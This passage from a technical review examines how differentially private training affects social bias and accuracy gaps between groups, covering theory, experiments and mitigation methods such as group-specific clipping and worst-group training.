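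The fairness half of the argument is sound, but the privacy half offers little protection. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might still extract a social security number from such a model without being able to tell which language it had leaked in. It also states that the assumptions rarely hold in practice. The argument does show that the definitions don't force a private model to treat languages unequally, but the paper points out that a model that answers at random shows this too.

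### A model pretrained with differential privacy

All these models were pretrained on public text without DP before private fine-tuning. Google trained VaultGemma-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, with DP from the start, at ε = 2. Any stereotypes it holds were therefore learned under DP, not retained from an earlier non-private stage.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared a differentially private model with two of Google's non-private models, using StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. In one version of StereoSet the model fills in a word, and in the other it chooses the next sentence. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one of them with a stereotype, on nine subjects such as race, age and disability. WinoBias uses sentences about people in various occupations to test whether the model prefers the pronoun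 that fits the stereotype. Its first type of sentence requires knowledge of the world to work out whom the pronoun refers to, while in the second type the grammar is enough.

The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotype.

| Test | VaultGemma-1B (DP) | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% |
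| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

VaultGemma has the lowest score on four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakens the memorised links between groups and stereotypes. This is plausible, but DP is meant to let a model learn patterns that many examples share, and stereotypes occur in many documents. On the second type of WinoBias sentence, VaultGemma preferred the stereotypical pronoun as often as the others did, so it has evidently learned some of these links.

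The advantage did not carry over to text that the models wrote themselves. The team had each model complete prompts about men and women and about Black and white people, then measured gaps between the groups in sentiment, toxicity and regard (how favourably the text portrays the group). Using two sets of prompts gave 12 comparisons. VaultGemma had the smallest gap in four of them, as many as one would expect by chance with three models. It had the smallest gap in three of the four comparisons of regard, but in none of those of sentiment.

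The other tests revealed little about bias because they were too hard for these models. When the team asked them to predict income, re-arrest and credit risk from descriptions of people, accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a three-option multiple-choice test of social bias, VaultGemma answered between 31% and 36% of the clear-cut questions correctly, which is also no better than guessing. It showed almost no preference for stereotyped answers, but random guessing would produce the same result.

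Even the lower stereotype scores may not be due to DP. Both comparison models differ from VaultGemma in more than privacy. Gemma-3-1B is the same size but from a newer model family, while Gemma-2-2B is from the same family but twice as large. On both versions of StereoSet, the two non-private models differ from each other by more than VaultGemma differs from Gemma-3-1B. Size, training data or other training details can therefore shift these scores by at least as much as the difference the study attributes to privacy.

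General ability is a likely factor in the stereotype scores. StereoSet also includes meaningless sentences, and a good language model should assign them lower probability than the meaningful ones. In the next-sentence version, VaultGemma did so in 86.9% of cases, Gemma-3-1B in 88.5% and Gemma-2-2B in 90.3%, the same order as their stereotype scores. A weaker model may show less preference for stereotypes only because it has learned less about the world, stereotypes included. Weaker ability could also explain the near-neutral 50.3% on the first type of WinoBias sentence, because a model that could not connect the pronoun with either person would score about 50%.

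To isolate the effect of DP, a developer would have to train a model with VaultGemma's architecture on the same data without clipping or noise. The developer could then compare VaultGemma with an earlier checkpoint of that model that had the same log loss, to test whether DP reduces stereotypes by more than the drop in general ability would predict.

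## Why private training can cost some groups more

Private training can harm a group more if the group has few examples, if clipping weakens or redirects the gradients it depends on, or if the features that identify its members are weak compared with the noise. Researchers have analyzed each explanation mathematically, mostly for models far simpler than a pretrained network. Each accounts for part of the problem, but none reliably predicts which group will be harmed most.

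### Too few examples

Differential privacy limits how much a few examples can change a model. If only those few examples show how to classify some kind of input, a private model cannot reliably learn to classify it. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove this idea formally in *How unfair is private learning?* They divide the data into subpopulations, such as people who match in hair colour, age group and whether they wear glasses, and assume that the labels of some subpopulations reveal nothing about the labels of others.

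Suppose a subpopulation has ℓ training examples that all share one label, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Sanyal and colleagues use a version of DP in which neighbouring datasets differ in the value of one record. Changing all ℓ labels can therefore change the probability of any prediction by at most a factor of e^(ℓε), ignoring δ. If ℓ is no more than (log 2)/ε, that factor is at most 2. A model that predicts "positive" with probability a when the examples are positive must then predict it with probability at least a/2 when they are negative. The same holds with the labels reversed, so on average the model must be wrong at least a third of the time. Their general result, which allows for δ, gives a minimum error rate of a sixth in this case.

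The proof applies to every private algorithm, but it is informative only under strict privacy. At ε = 0.1, it covers subpopulations with up to about six examples. At ε = 1, the size limit, log 2/ε, is less than one example, so the proof covers no subpopulation in the training data.

A simple algorithm from the same paper shows how quickly the problem eases as ε rises. It flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and then gives each subpopulation the most common label among its examples. With five examples, it is wrong 45% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 12% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 8, it is wrong only 0.03% of the time, even with a single example. Real photographs are harder to classify because no two are identical, but the privacy guarantee alone evidently does not force a model to fail on a class with hundreds of examples.

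DP-SGD can still fail on such a class, and its accuracy there depends on more than the number of examples. Three experiments reduced one MNIST digit to about 500 training images. With private training, accuracy on that digit was 26% in Esipova and colleagues' experiment at ε = 5.9, 77% in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's at ε = 6.23, and 93% in Xu and Chen's *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) at the stricter ε = 3. Xu and Chen reduced the fives, while the other two experiments reduced the eights, and they used half as many images of the other digits. Without privacy, Esipova and colleagues' network reached 84% on eights, compared with 97% for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. Differences in networks and training settings probably account for much of the range in private accuracy.

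In their first theorem, Sanyal and colleagues also prove that a private model can have an overall error of at most 2.5% while its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The theorem assumes that the model never misclassifies a subpopulation with two or more examples. No model can meet this assumption at the privacy levels the theorem covers (ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01), because changing two labels would have to change its prediction with certainty.

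The second theorem allows such mistakes and guarantees a much smaller gap. With two equally likely labels and rare subpopulations making up 20% of the data, the guaranteed gap is at most about 13 points. Some of that gap would exist even without privacy. If there are as many rare subpopulations as training examples, about 82% of those subpopulations never appear in the training data, so any model has to guess their labels.

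The experiments in the same paper suggest that rarity matters but is not enough by itself. The team trained a ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces as male or female and divided the faces into subpopulations by 11 other attributes. Stricter privacy widened the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on subpopulations with fewer than 40 test images. Private training did not have this effect when the team used a different set of 11 attributes, even though the subpopulations were very similar in size to those in the first set.

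### Separating the effects of clipping and noise

Tran and colleagues examine what clipping and noise each do to a group's loss in a single training step. Let g_a be the average gradient of group a and g the average gradient of the whole dataset. H_a is the group's Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply its loss curves. If the parameters move by −ηu, the group's loss changes by approximately

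−η g_a·u + (η²/2) uᵀH_a u.

In ordinary training, u is the batch gradient g_B. In DP-SGD, it is the clipped batch gradient ḡ_B plus noise with standard deviation ν = σC/B in each coordinate. Subtracting the ordinary change from the private one, and averaging over batches and noise, gives the group's excessive risk for that step. It has two parts, where ḡ is the average clipped gradient:

- clipping: η g_a·(g − ḡ) + (η²/2) E[ḡ_BᵀH_aḡ_B − g_BᵀH_a g_B]
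- noise: (η²/2) ν² Tr(H_a)

The trace, Tr(H_a), adds up the curvature of the group's loss over all parameters. Noise drops out of the first-order term because its average is zero. It still raises the loss on average where the loss curves upward, and a random step from the bottom of a steep valley raises it more than the same step in a shallow one. Tran and colleagues leave the division by B out of their noise term, which changes the term's size but not which group it affects more.

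Clipping hurts a group most when it removes parameter movement that would have reduced that group's loss. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4), suppose each gradient comes from a different group and C = 1. To first order, one step lowers the loss of the first group, which has the longer gradient, by 12.15η without clipping but only 2.15η with it. Clipping slightly helps the second group, whose loss falls by 0.055η instead of rising by 0.225η.

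For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, Tran and colleagues prove that clipping costs group a more than group b whenever

‖g_a‖(p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ 5C/2 + ‖g_b‖(1 + p_b + p_b²/2),

where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data. This condition is very demanding for a small group. A group with 10% of the data would need an average gradient more than 24 times as long as the other group's. Clipping can do harm long before that point, so failing the condition does not mean that a group is safe. On the Adult income data, Esipova and colleagues found that the lower bound behind the condition was negative at every step, even though clipping did cost one group more.

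The split also applies only to a single step from the same starting point. After many steps, the private and non-private models have different parameters, so the per-step terms do not add up to the finished model's excessive risk.

### Large inputs and borderline predictions

For a linear classifier with softmax outputs, the two costs depend on simple properties of each example. If x is the input, f the list of predicted probabilities and y the true label as a list of zeros and a one, then

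gradient length = ‖f − y‖ · ‖x‖, and Tr(H) = (1 − Σ f_k²) · ‖x‖².

Doubling the length of the input vector doubles the gradient, which makes clipping more likely, and quadruples the loss added by noise. Noise also adds more loss near the decision boundary. With two classes, the factor 1 − Σ f_k² is 0.5 for a prediction of 50% and 0.095 for one of 95%, so the same noise adds about five times as much loss at 50%. Clipping has its greatest effect on confident mistakes, for which ‖f − y‖ is largest. A group with many borderline cases could therefore lose accuracy because of noise, and a group with many confident errors because of clipping.

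Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern in small models trained on tabular data. When they added noise once to a trained logistic regression model, groups with larger Hessian traces tended to have higher excessive risk. In a private network with one hidden layer, inputs with larger norms tended to have larger gradient norms, though this correlation weakened as training progressed. Groups with larger input norms also tended to have higher excessive risk. Group size seemed to matter little.

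These results are correlations, and people with unusually large values in tabular data may be hard to classify for other reasons. In deep networks, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions, so the trace is a less reliable measure of how much noise increases the loss.

The formulas apply exactly to a linear probe, with the pretrained features as x. If the pretrained network scales its features to similar lengths, input size is largely removed as a cause, but predictions near the decision boundary remain vulnerable. A group would have more of these predictions if the pretrained network separated its classes less clearly.

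### Changes in gradient direction

Clipping changes the length and direction of the average gradient. Esipova and colleagues argue that the change in direction, which they call gradient misalignment, is the main cause of disparate impact. A higher learning rate can make up for shorter gradients but not for a change in direction. The error in direction can build up over many steps if clipping keeps weakening the same group's gradients.

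They write the clipped batch gradient as ḡ_B = r·M g_B, where r = ‖ḡ_B‖/‖g_B‖ is the change in length and the matrix M rotates the gradient. The first-order cost of clipping for group a then splits into

- length: η g_a·E[(1 − r) g_B]
- direction: η g_a·E[r(g_B − M g_B)]

In the two-gradient example, clipping leaves the first group's loss 10η higher after one step than it would otherwise be, with 9.7η due to the gradient's change in length and 0.3η to its change in direction. This is consistent with the argument because later steps or a higher learning rate can make up for the effect of shortening. The split also depends on the order of the changes, and rotating the gradient before shortening it raises the direction part to about 1.5η. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can be divided in other ways.

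One experiment compared the effects of clipping's changes to gradient length and direction over a whole training run, using two networks trained without privacy noise on a version of MNIST with few images of the digit 8. One network used gradients with the original direction but the clipped length, while the other used the clipped direction but the original length.

| What clipping changed | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights | Loss on twos | Loss on eights |
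|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.076 | 0.518 |

Accuracy on eights was 9.4 points lower with the change in direction than with the change in length, while accuracy on twos was only 2.2 points lower. The losses in the first row are probably training losses. They are too low to have been measured on the same images as the accuracies, since every wrong answer has a log loss of at least 0.69.

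The comparison supports the idea that direction matters more, but it did not include a matching network trained without clipping. In the team's main MNIST experiment, the non-private network classified 84.3% of eights correctly, almost the same as the direction-only network here. The settings may have differed between the two experiments, so the size of the harm relative to ordinary training is unclear. The two networks in the test also took steps of different lengths, so tuning the learning rate separately for each would have been fairer.

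Misalignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that clipping alone lowered accuracy on their rare digit by four points, while clipping and noise together lowered it by 20. Esipova and colleagues point out that noise tends to cancel out over training, whereas bias from clipping accumulates. However, if clipping leaves a rare group with only a weak signal, training may end before that signal stands out from the noise.

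Other results from the same team further support misalignment as an explanation. The team proves that the change in direction adds more loss for one group than another when clipping turns the update sufficiently further away from that group's own gradient. On the Adult dataset, this condition closely tracked the difference between the groups. Methods that nearly preserve the gradient's direction also narrowed the gaps in the team's experiments.

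### Weak features

Xu and Chen combine group size, clipping and noise in one formula. They study artificial images with two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random background. Within each class, the majority group shares one identifying feature and the minority group shares a different one. The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network in which only the first layer is trained.

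They define a group's feature-to-noise ratio as F = ‖u‖/ν, where ‖u‖ is the strength of the group's feature and ν is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate of the update. A group with faint features has a low ratio. If p is the group's share of the data, its test loss after T steps is, with high probability, at most

exp(−Ω(ΛpT‖u‖²/m))·L₀ + O(1/(√n·pΛ)) + O(m/(ΛpF)).

Ω and O hide constant factors, n is the number of training examples, and m is the number of filters per class. The clipping factor is Λ = C/(‖u‖ + τ√d), where τ is the strength of the random background and d is the number of values in a patch.

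- The first is what remains of the initial loss L₀. It shrinks exponentially as training continues.
- The second is the error from learning from a limited sample, which falls as n grows.
- The third is the error from privacy noise. More training does not remove it, and for a fixed privacy budget it grows in proportion to √T because more steps require more noise.

Replacing ν with σC/B makes the third term easier to interpret. Apart from constant factors, it becomes

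(mσ/(Bp)) · (1 + τ√d/‖u‖).

Bp is the average number of the group's examples in a batch. Halving the group's share of the data doubles this term, while doubling the batch size halves it if σ stays the same. Making the feature stronger reduces the term when the background is strong, but hardly reduces it once ‖u‖ is much larger than τ√d.

The formula gives only an upper bound on loss, so it cannot prove that one group will do worse than another. One group's loss might be at most 0.5 and another's at most 0.2, while both have an actual loss of 0.1. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, with a privacy term proportional to 1/(pF²), which is better evidence that weak features lead to some unavoidable loss. But using these bounds to rank two groups would require one group's lower bound to exceed the other's upper bound, and neither can be calculated for a real model because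 the constants are unknown.

A two-layer network also lacks much of what could protect a small group in a pretrained model. Xu and Chen assume that the groups' features are orthogonal, so learning one group's features does not help the network learn another's. Real groups often share features, as younger and older patients with pneumonia may.

Their experiments are consistent with the formula but do not test its parts separately. In the artificial data, the groups with the strongest features generally also had the most examples. For real images, the team weakened the features by shrinking each picture inside a plain border, and trained small networks at ε = 3. When the border setting rose from 0% to 75%, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer's accuracy on MNIST fell only from 93% to 91%. Shrinking a picture also removes detail, so accuracy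 might have fallen without privacy too.

A more direct test of class size varied the number of fives in the training data and kept 3,000 images of each of the other digits. Accuracy on fives was 97% with 3,000 fives, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100.

### Unusual examples

Even a large group can contain unusual examples, such as a badly written seven, that cannot be recognised from the features common to their class. Networks trained without DP often learn to classify these examples by memorising details of similar training examples, but DP limits this memorisation.

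*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in another two-layer network. Each class has a shared signal and its own background patterns. The paper calls an example long-tailed if its background pattern strongly matches what a non-private network has memorised.

In their error bounds, the shared signal grows in proportion to the number of examples in the class, while the benefit of memorised patterns grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 examples, those factors are 100 and 10. Privacy noise also reduces the benefit of memorised patterns by an amount that grows with √(d + L²), where d is the input dimension and L measures how unusual the example is. The reduction for the shared signal does not grow with d. In their simulations d is 1,000, so √d is about 32.

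The analysis gives a good reason to expect private models to do worse on unusual examples. It does not prove the paper's stronger conclusion that error on these examples is higher than overall error, because it compares only upper bounds on the two errors.

The experiments give this some support. In the simulations, private training greatly reduced the match between the network's weights and the background patterns. The team also trained networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and picked out the test images that added most to the variation within their class. Private networks were much less accurate on these images than on the most typical ones, while non-private networks were almost equally accurate on both.

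The private networks were also less accurate overall, and a weaker non-private network might fail first on the same unusual images. On CIFAR-10, Berrada and colleagues found that stopping a non-private model early reproduced the private model's low accuracy on cats. Repeating the comparison at equal overall accuracy would show how much of the loss on unusual images comes from suppressed memorisation.

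### Pretraining on different data

A pretrained network should need to learn less from a small group's private examples if it already represents the features that matter for that group. Xu and Chen model what happens when those features change. Their network first learns two features without privacy, and the private data then contain the same features rotated by an angle θ.

Only the first term of the bound, the remaining initial loss, depends on the angle θ. In this model, pretraining can lower the starting loss, but it does not reduce the lasting error from noise for a given number of steps. A lower starting loss can still help under a fixed privacy budget, because the network needs fewer steps and each step can use less noise. If θ is large enough, though, the pretrained network may start with a higher loss than a randomly initialized one, and pretraining could then do harm.

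To test this on real images, Xu and Chen pretrained networks on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images. They then rotated the test images, used some to privately fine-tune the networks at ε = 3, and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Data and network | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
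| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

Xu and Chen report no non-private fine-tuning on the same rotated images, so some of the drop from 91% to 37% could come from having too few images to adapt to the rotation, with or without privacy. At 0°, the networks also had little left to learn because the private images came from the same dataset as the pretraining images. Xu and Chen also do not report private training from scratch on the rotated images, so it is unclear whether pretraining ever became worse than no pretraining.

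The experiment measured average accuracy and did not compare groups, but a group whose images look less like the pretraining data would plausibly lose more accuracy. The chest X-ray results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues are consistent with this. Pretraining on other X-rays protected the worst-off group better than pretraining on web images, although the models also differed in other ways.

### Damage to pretrained features

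Private fine-tuning can damage pretrained features even when they suit the private data. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this damage to the new output layer, whose random initial weights do not fit the pretrained features.

A small linear network shows how this happens. Its prediction is f(x) = v·Bx, where B computes the pretrained features and v is the new output layer. For squared error, the gradient with respect to B is (f(x) − y)·v·xᵀ. While v is random, this gradient changes the features in random directions, mostly in response to errors caused by the output layer itself. Training v first, with B frozen, reduces these errors and makes the direction of the updates more useful before the features begin to change. Ke and colleagues prove that this two-stage method can reduce the distortion in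 a two-layer network.

Their earlier version, *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024), gives a simple account of when a linear probe should be enough. After long training, the probe's expected loss is at most q + kν², where q is the lowest loss possible with the frozen features, k is the number of features and ν² is the noise variance in their model. The bound for full fine-tuning has no q term, because the features can improve, but its noise term grows with the input dimension. The bounds therefore suggest that the linear probe will do better when the pretrained features are good and the noise is strong, but they do not prove it, because these too are upper bounds.

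The 2024 experiments broadly match this prediction. The two-stage method trained only the last layer for half of its passes and the whole network for the other half. The table shows test accuracy at different noise levels σ, where σ = 0 means non-private training.

| Network and private data | σ | Linear probe | Last layer first | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
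| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| Vision transformer, STL-10 | 0 | 95.7% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Vision transformer, STL-10 | 0.1 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| Vision transformer, STL-10 | 5.0 | 93.2% | 91.5% | 53.9% |

At σ = 0.3, training the last layer first gave ResNet-50 the best result of the three methods, about 5 points above the linear probe and 13 above full fine-tuning. At higher noise levels, training only the last layer worked slightly better. Both stages use the same private data and share one privacy budget, so training the last layer first leaves less of the budget for training the features.

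Noise does not explain all the losses. The ResNet-50 linear probe's accuracy fell by 21 points between σ = 0 and σ = 0.1, then by less than one point as σ rose from 0.1 to 1. Clipping may have caused the first drop, but Ke and colleagues' theory does not include it. Accuracy also measures changes in the features only indirectly.

The training settings probably also contributed to the collapse of full fine-tuning. The experiments used batches of only 64, whereas Soham De and colleagues reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with a different network pretrained on ImageNet. *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* offers more direct evidence by measuring how well features from the intermediate layers of vision transformers separate the classes. Noise could severely degrade those features when the settings were poorly chosen, especially under strict privacy, but it had only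 a limited effect when they were well tuned.

Damaged features might hurt a small group most, because the network has few private examples of that group from which to relearn them. Ke and colleagues' accuracy results are averages over all test images, so they cannot confirm this. Measuring each group's accuracy after a linear probe, full fine-tuning and the two-stage method, all at the same ε, would show whether protecting the features also helps small groups.

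## Training methods that narrow the gap between groups

Researchers have modified DP-SGD in several ways to narrow the gaps it causes between groups. Each method below narrowed a gap in at least one experiment, but part of the improvement may come from higher clipping thresholds and learning rates, which ordinary DP-SGD can also use. Most of the experiments used small networks trained from scratch. The exception is worst-group training, which was tested on a pretrained face classifier and greatly improved its performance on the rarest group.

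### Separate clipping thresholds

The groups that lose the most accuracy under DP tend to have the largest gradients. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) introduces DPSGD-F, which gives these groups a higher clipping threshold. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for the people the finished model is used on.

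1. For each group k, count how many gradients in the batch are longer than a base threshold C₀ and how many are not.
2. Add Gaussian noise to all the counts.
3. From the noisy counts, estimate sₖ, the share of the group's gradients that are longer than C₀, and s, the same share for the whole batch.
4. Clip the group's gradients at Cₖ = C₀(1 + sₖ/s).
5. Sum the clipped gradients and add noise scaled to the largest Cₖ.

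Suppose C₀ is 1 and a minority makes up a tenth of the batch. If 80% of the minority's gradients and 20% of the majority's are longer than C₀, then s is 26%. The minority's threshold is about 4.1 and the majority's about 1.8.

Setting the thresholds uses little of the privacy budget, because adding one person changes only one count, by one. Xu and colleagues give the counts ten times the noise multiplier they use for the gradients, which takes up about 0.01 of the total ε. But that much noise can exceed a small group's count. In their MNIST experiment, 500 of 54,649 training images were eights, so a batch of 256 contained 2.3 eights on average, while the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8. The threshold for eights at any single step therefore depended more on chance than on their gradients.

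The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each private method lost on MNIST at ε = 6.55, compared with non-private training.

| Method | All digits | Twos | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Group thresholds, C₀ = 1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

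Group clipping thresholds almost eliminated the disparate impact of privacy, but raising the common threshold C from 1 to 5 removed most of it. The learning rate was the same in every run, so a higher threshold also allowed larger steps. Losses were still falling at C = 5, which suggests that the DP-SGD model with C = 1 was badly tuned.

Reweighting multiplies the clipped gradients of rare groups by a weight, about 11 for the eights in this experiment, so the noise has to grow by the same factor. The method equalised the losses by raising them for the common digits.

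Group size was also a poor predictor of which group lost more accuracy on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for men than for women on both, although men were the majority in Adult and the two groups were about equally large in Dutch. Using separate thresholds for each group reduced the difference between the sexes from 4.6 to 1.3 percentage points on Adult and from 10.7 to 0.7 on Dutch.

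These results may come from training with too little noise for the stated ε. Esipova and colleagues list the algorithm as they found it in Xu and colleagues' code, and their listing scales the noise to C₀ instead of the largest group threshold. The largest threshold on MNIST was close to 3, so if the listing is correct, the effective noise multiplier was about 0.27 instead of 0.8, and the true ε was much higher than the stated one. The listing could be wrong, since Esipova and colleagues also describe the noise as scaled to the largest threshold.

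Xu and colleagues used logistic regression and a convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, and they describe no pretraining. The method might do little for pretrained language models, because Li and colleagues found that these models work best when the threshold clips almost every gradient. If every gradient is longer than C₀, then sₖ and s are both 1, and the method is the same as DP-SGD with a threshold of 2C₀ for every group.

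### Fairness terms in the loss

Tran and colleagues leave the threshold alone and penalise the model for the two causes of unequal excessive risk that they identified, clipping and noise. Training minimises

L(θ; D) + Σₐ ( γ₁ |(gₐ − g)·(g − ḡ)| + γ₂ |Uₐ − U| ).

The vector g − ḡ is the part of the average gradient that clipping removes. Its product with gₐ − g measures how much more that removal raises group a's loss than the whole population's. Uₐ is the group's average of 1 − Σfₖ², which is large when its predictions lie close to the decision boundary, and U is the same average over the whole population. Tran and colleagues use these averages in place of the Hessian trace, which takes a lot of computation. The developer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

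With suitable weights, the method lowered the excessive risks of two groups in a bank marketing dataset and narrowed the gap between them. The experiment used a network with one hidden layer. Tran and colleagues did not study how to choose the weights, and say that selecting them automatically would use more of the privacy budget.

Esipova and colleagues got mixed results when they tried the method with both weights set to 1. On Adult, it reduced the difference in excessive risk between men and women from 0.17 to 0.05, but privacy widened the accuracy gap by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 6.9 under DP-SGD. On Dutch, the difference in excessive risk grew from 0.018 to 0.026, but privacy widened the accuracy gap by 1.4 points, compared with 3.4 under DP-SGD.

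The privacy guarantee of the listed version is also doubtful. The penalty added to each example's loss depends on averages over the whole batch, so one person's record can change every clipped gradient in the batch, not just its own. Noise scaled to a single clipping threshold does not cover that.

The method needs group labels during training, and the available code handles only two groups. Esipova and colleagues could not get it to run on their small convolutional networks. Running it on a pretrained network would be even harder, because the first penalty contains gradients, so minimising it requires second derivatives.

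### One scale for all gradients

DPSGD-Global-Adapt, the method of Esipova and colleagues, needs no group labels, which helps where the law or company policy forbids collecting them. It builds on the global clipping of Bu and colleagues, which multiplies gradients of length Z or less by C/Z and discards longer ones. Discarding them could hurt small groups, whose gradients are often the longest, so DPSGD-Global-Adapt shortens them to length C instead.

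It also adjusts Z during training. At each step, it counts the gradients longer than τZ, where τ is a tolerance such as 0.7, adds noise to the count and divides by the batch size to get a noisy share b̃. Then

Z ← Z · exp(b̃ − η_Z).

All the experiments use η_Z = 0.1. With this setting, Z falls by about 10% per step if no gradient is longer than τZ and holds steady if about 10% of gradients are. Counting these gradients uses so little of the privacy budget that ε stays the same to three significant digits.

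A rule that allows 10% of gradients to be longer than Z can still fail to adjust for a very small group. In the MNIST experiment, images of the digit 8 made up about 1% of the training images, so the rule could leave Z unchanged even if all of their gradients were longer than Z.

The table shows the disparate impact of privacy on accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The groups are twos and eights on MNIST, faces with and without glasses on CelebA, and men and women on the census data. The privacy budget ε ranged from 2.3 on the Dutch dataset to 5.9 on MNIST.

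| Method | MNIST | CelebA | Adult | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 48.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Group thresholds | 16.4 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Global clipping | 14.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 12.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt had the smallest disparate impact on every dataset, without lowering accuracy for the better-off group. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 74.0% under DP-SGD to 84.5% on faces with glasses, and from 86.5% to 94.2% on the other faces.

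However, the method is closer to ordinary DP-SGD than it looks. For any gradient g,

min(C/Z, C/‖g‖) · g = (C/Z) · min(1, Z/‖g‖) · g.

The right-hand side is ordinary clipping at threshold Z, multiplied by C/Z. The noise's standard deviation, σC, is also C/Z times that of DP-SGD at threshold Z. DPSGD-Global-Adapt is therefore DP-SGD with threshold Z and learning rate ηC/Z, plus a rule for adjusting Z.

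The gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4) from the earlier example show this. With C = 1 and Z = 2.5, the method turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.12, −0.16), whose average is (0.36, 0.32). Ordinary clipping at 2.5 gives an average of (0.9, 0.8), which points in the same direction, about 42 degrees from the first axis. The angle is 47 degrees without clipping and 24 with clipping at 1, so the method gets closer to the unclipped direction because its threshold is higher.

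The experiments compare DP-SGD at a clipping threshold of 1 or less with a version whose threshold starts at 50 or 100. The learning rates also differed. With both changes, a single example could move the parameters ten times as far in one step as under DP-SGD on MNIST and CelebA, and twenty times as far on Adult. Some of the improvement may come from these larger steps. The results on the Dutch dataset are better evidence that the higher threshold itself helps, because a single example could move the parameters only 1.25 times as far as under DP-SGD.

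Demelius and colleagues retested DPSGD-Global-Adapt over the same range of settings as DP-SGD and found the benefit much less reliable. At matching settings, it usually did better than DP-SGD on Adult, CelebA and ACS Employment. On Compas it mostly made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, and on MNIST it occasionally widened the gap.

When they tuned both DP-SGD and DPSGD-Global-Adapt for overall accuracy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on CelebA and MNIST but on none of the four tabular datasets. They conclude that it is a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD because it rarely does harm, but that it may not be enough to prevent unfairness. They tried clipping thresholds only up to 1 for DP-SGD. Testing thresholds of 10 and 100 as well would show whether DPSGD-Global-Adapt's remaining advantage on images comes only from a higher threshold.

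Neither team used a pretrained model. A high clipping threshold may work less well for pretrained models because it adds more noise relative to the typical gradient.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimization, or worst-group training, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

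minimise over θ: max over groups g of L(θ; D_g).

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, combined this with DP-SGD on five datasets. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. They also fine-tuned the last layers of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to classify blog posts by topic and Trustpilot reviews as positive or negative, with separate datasets for British and American reviews. They trained a fifth model from scratch to predict, from audio features of a company's earnings calls, how much its share price would fluctuate.

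The table shows the gap between the best and worst groups, and the overall score under worst-group training. The scores are accuracy for faces, F1 (which combines precision and recall) for blogs, and squared error for calls, where lower is better.

| Data | Gap, ordinary, non-private | Gap, ordinary, ε ≈ 1 | Gap, worst-group, non-private | Gap, worst-group, ε ≈ 1 | Score, worst-group, non-private | Score, worst-group, ε ≈ 1 |
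|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.556 | 0.770 | 0.514 | 0.056 | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| Blogs | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.630 |
| Earnings calls | 0.302 | 0.573 | 0.221 | 0.421 | 0.814 | 0.833 |

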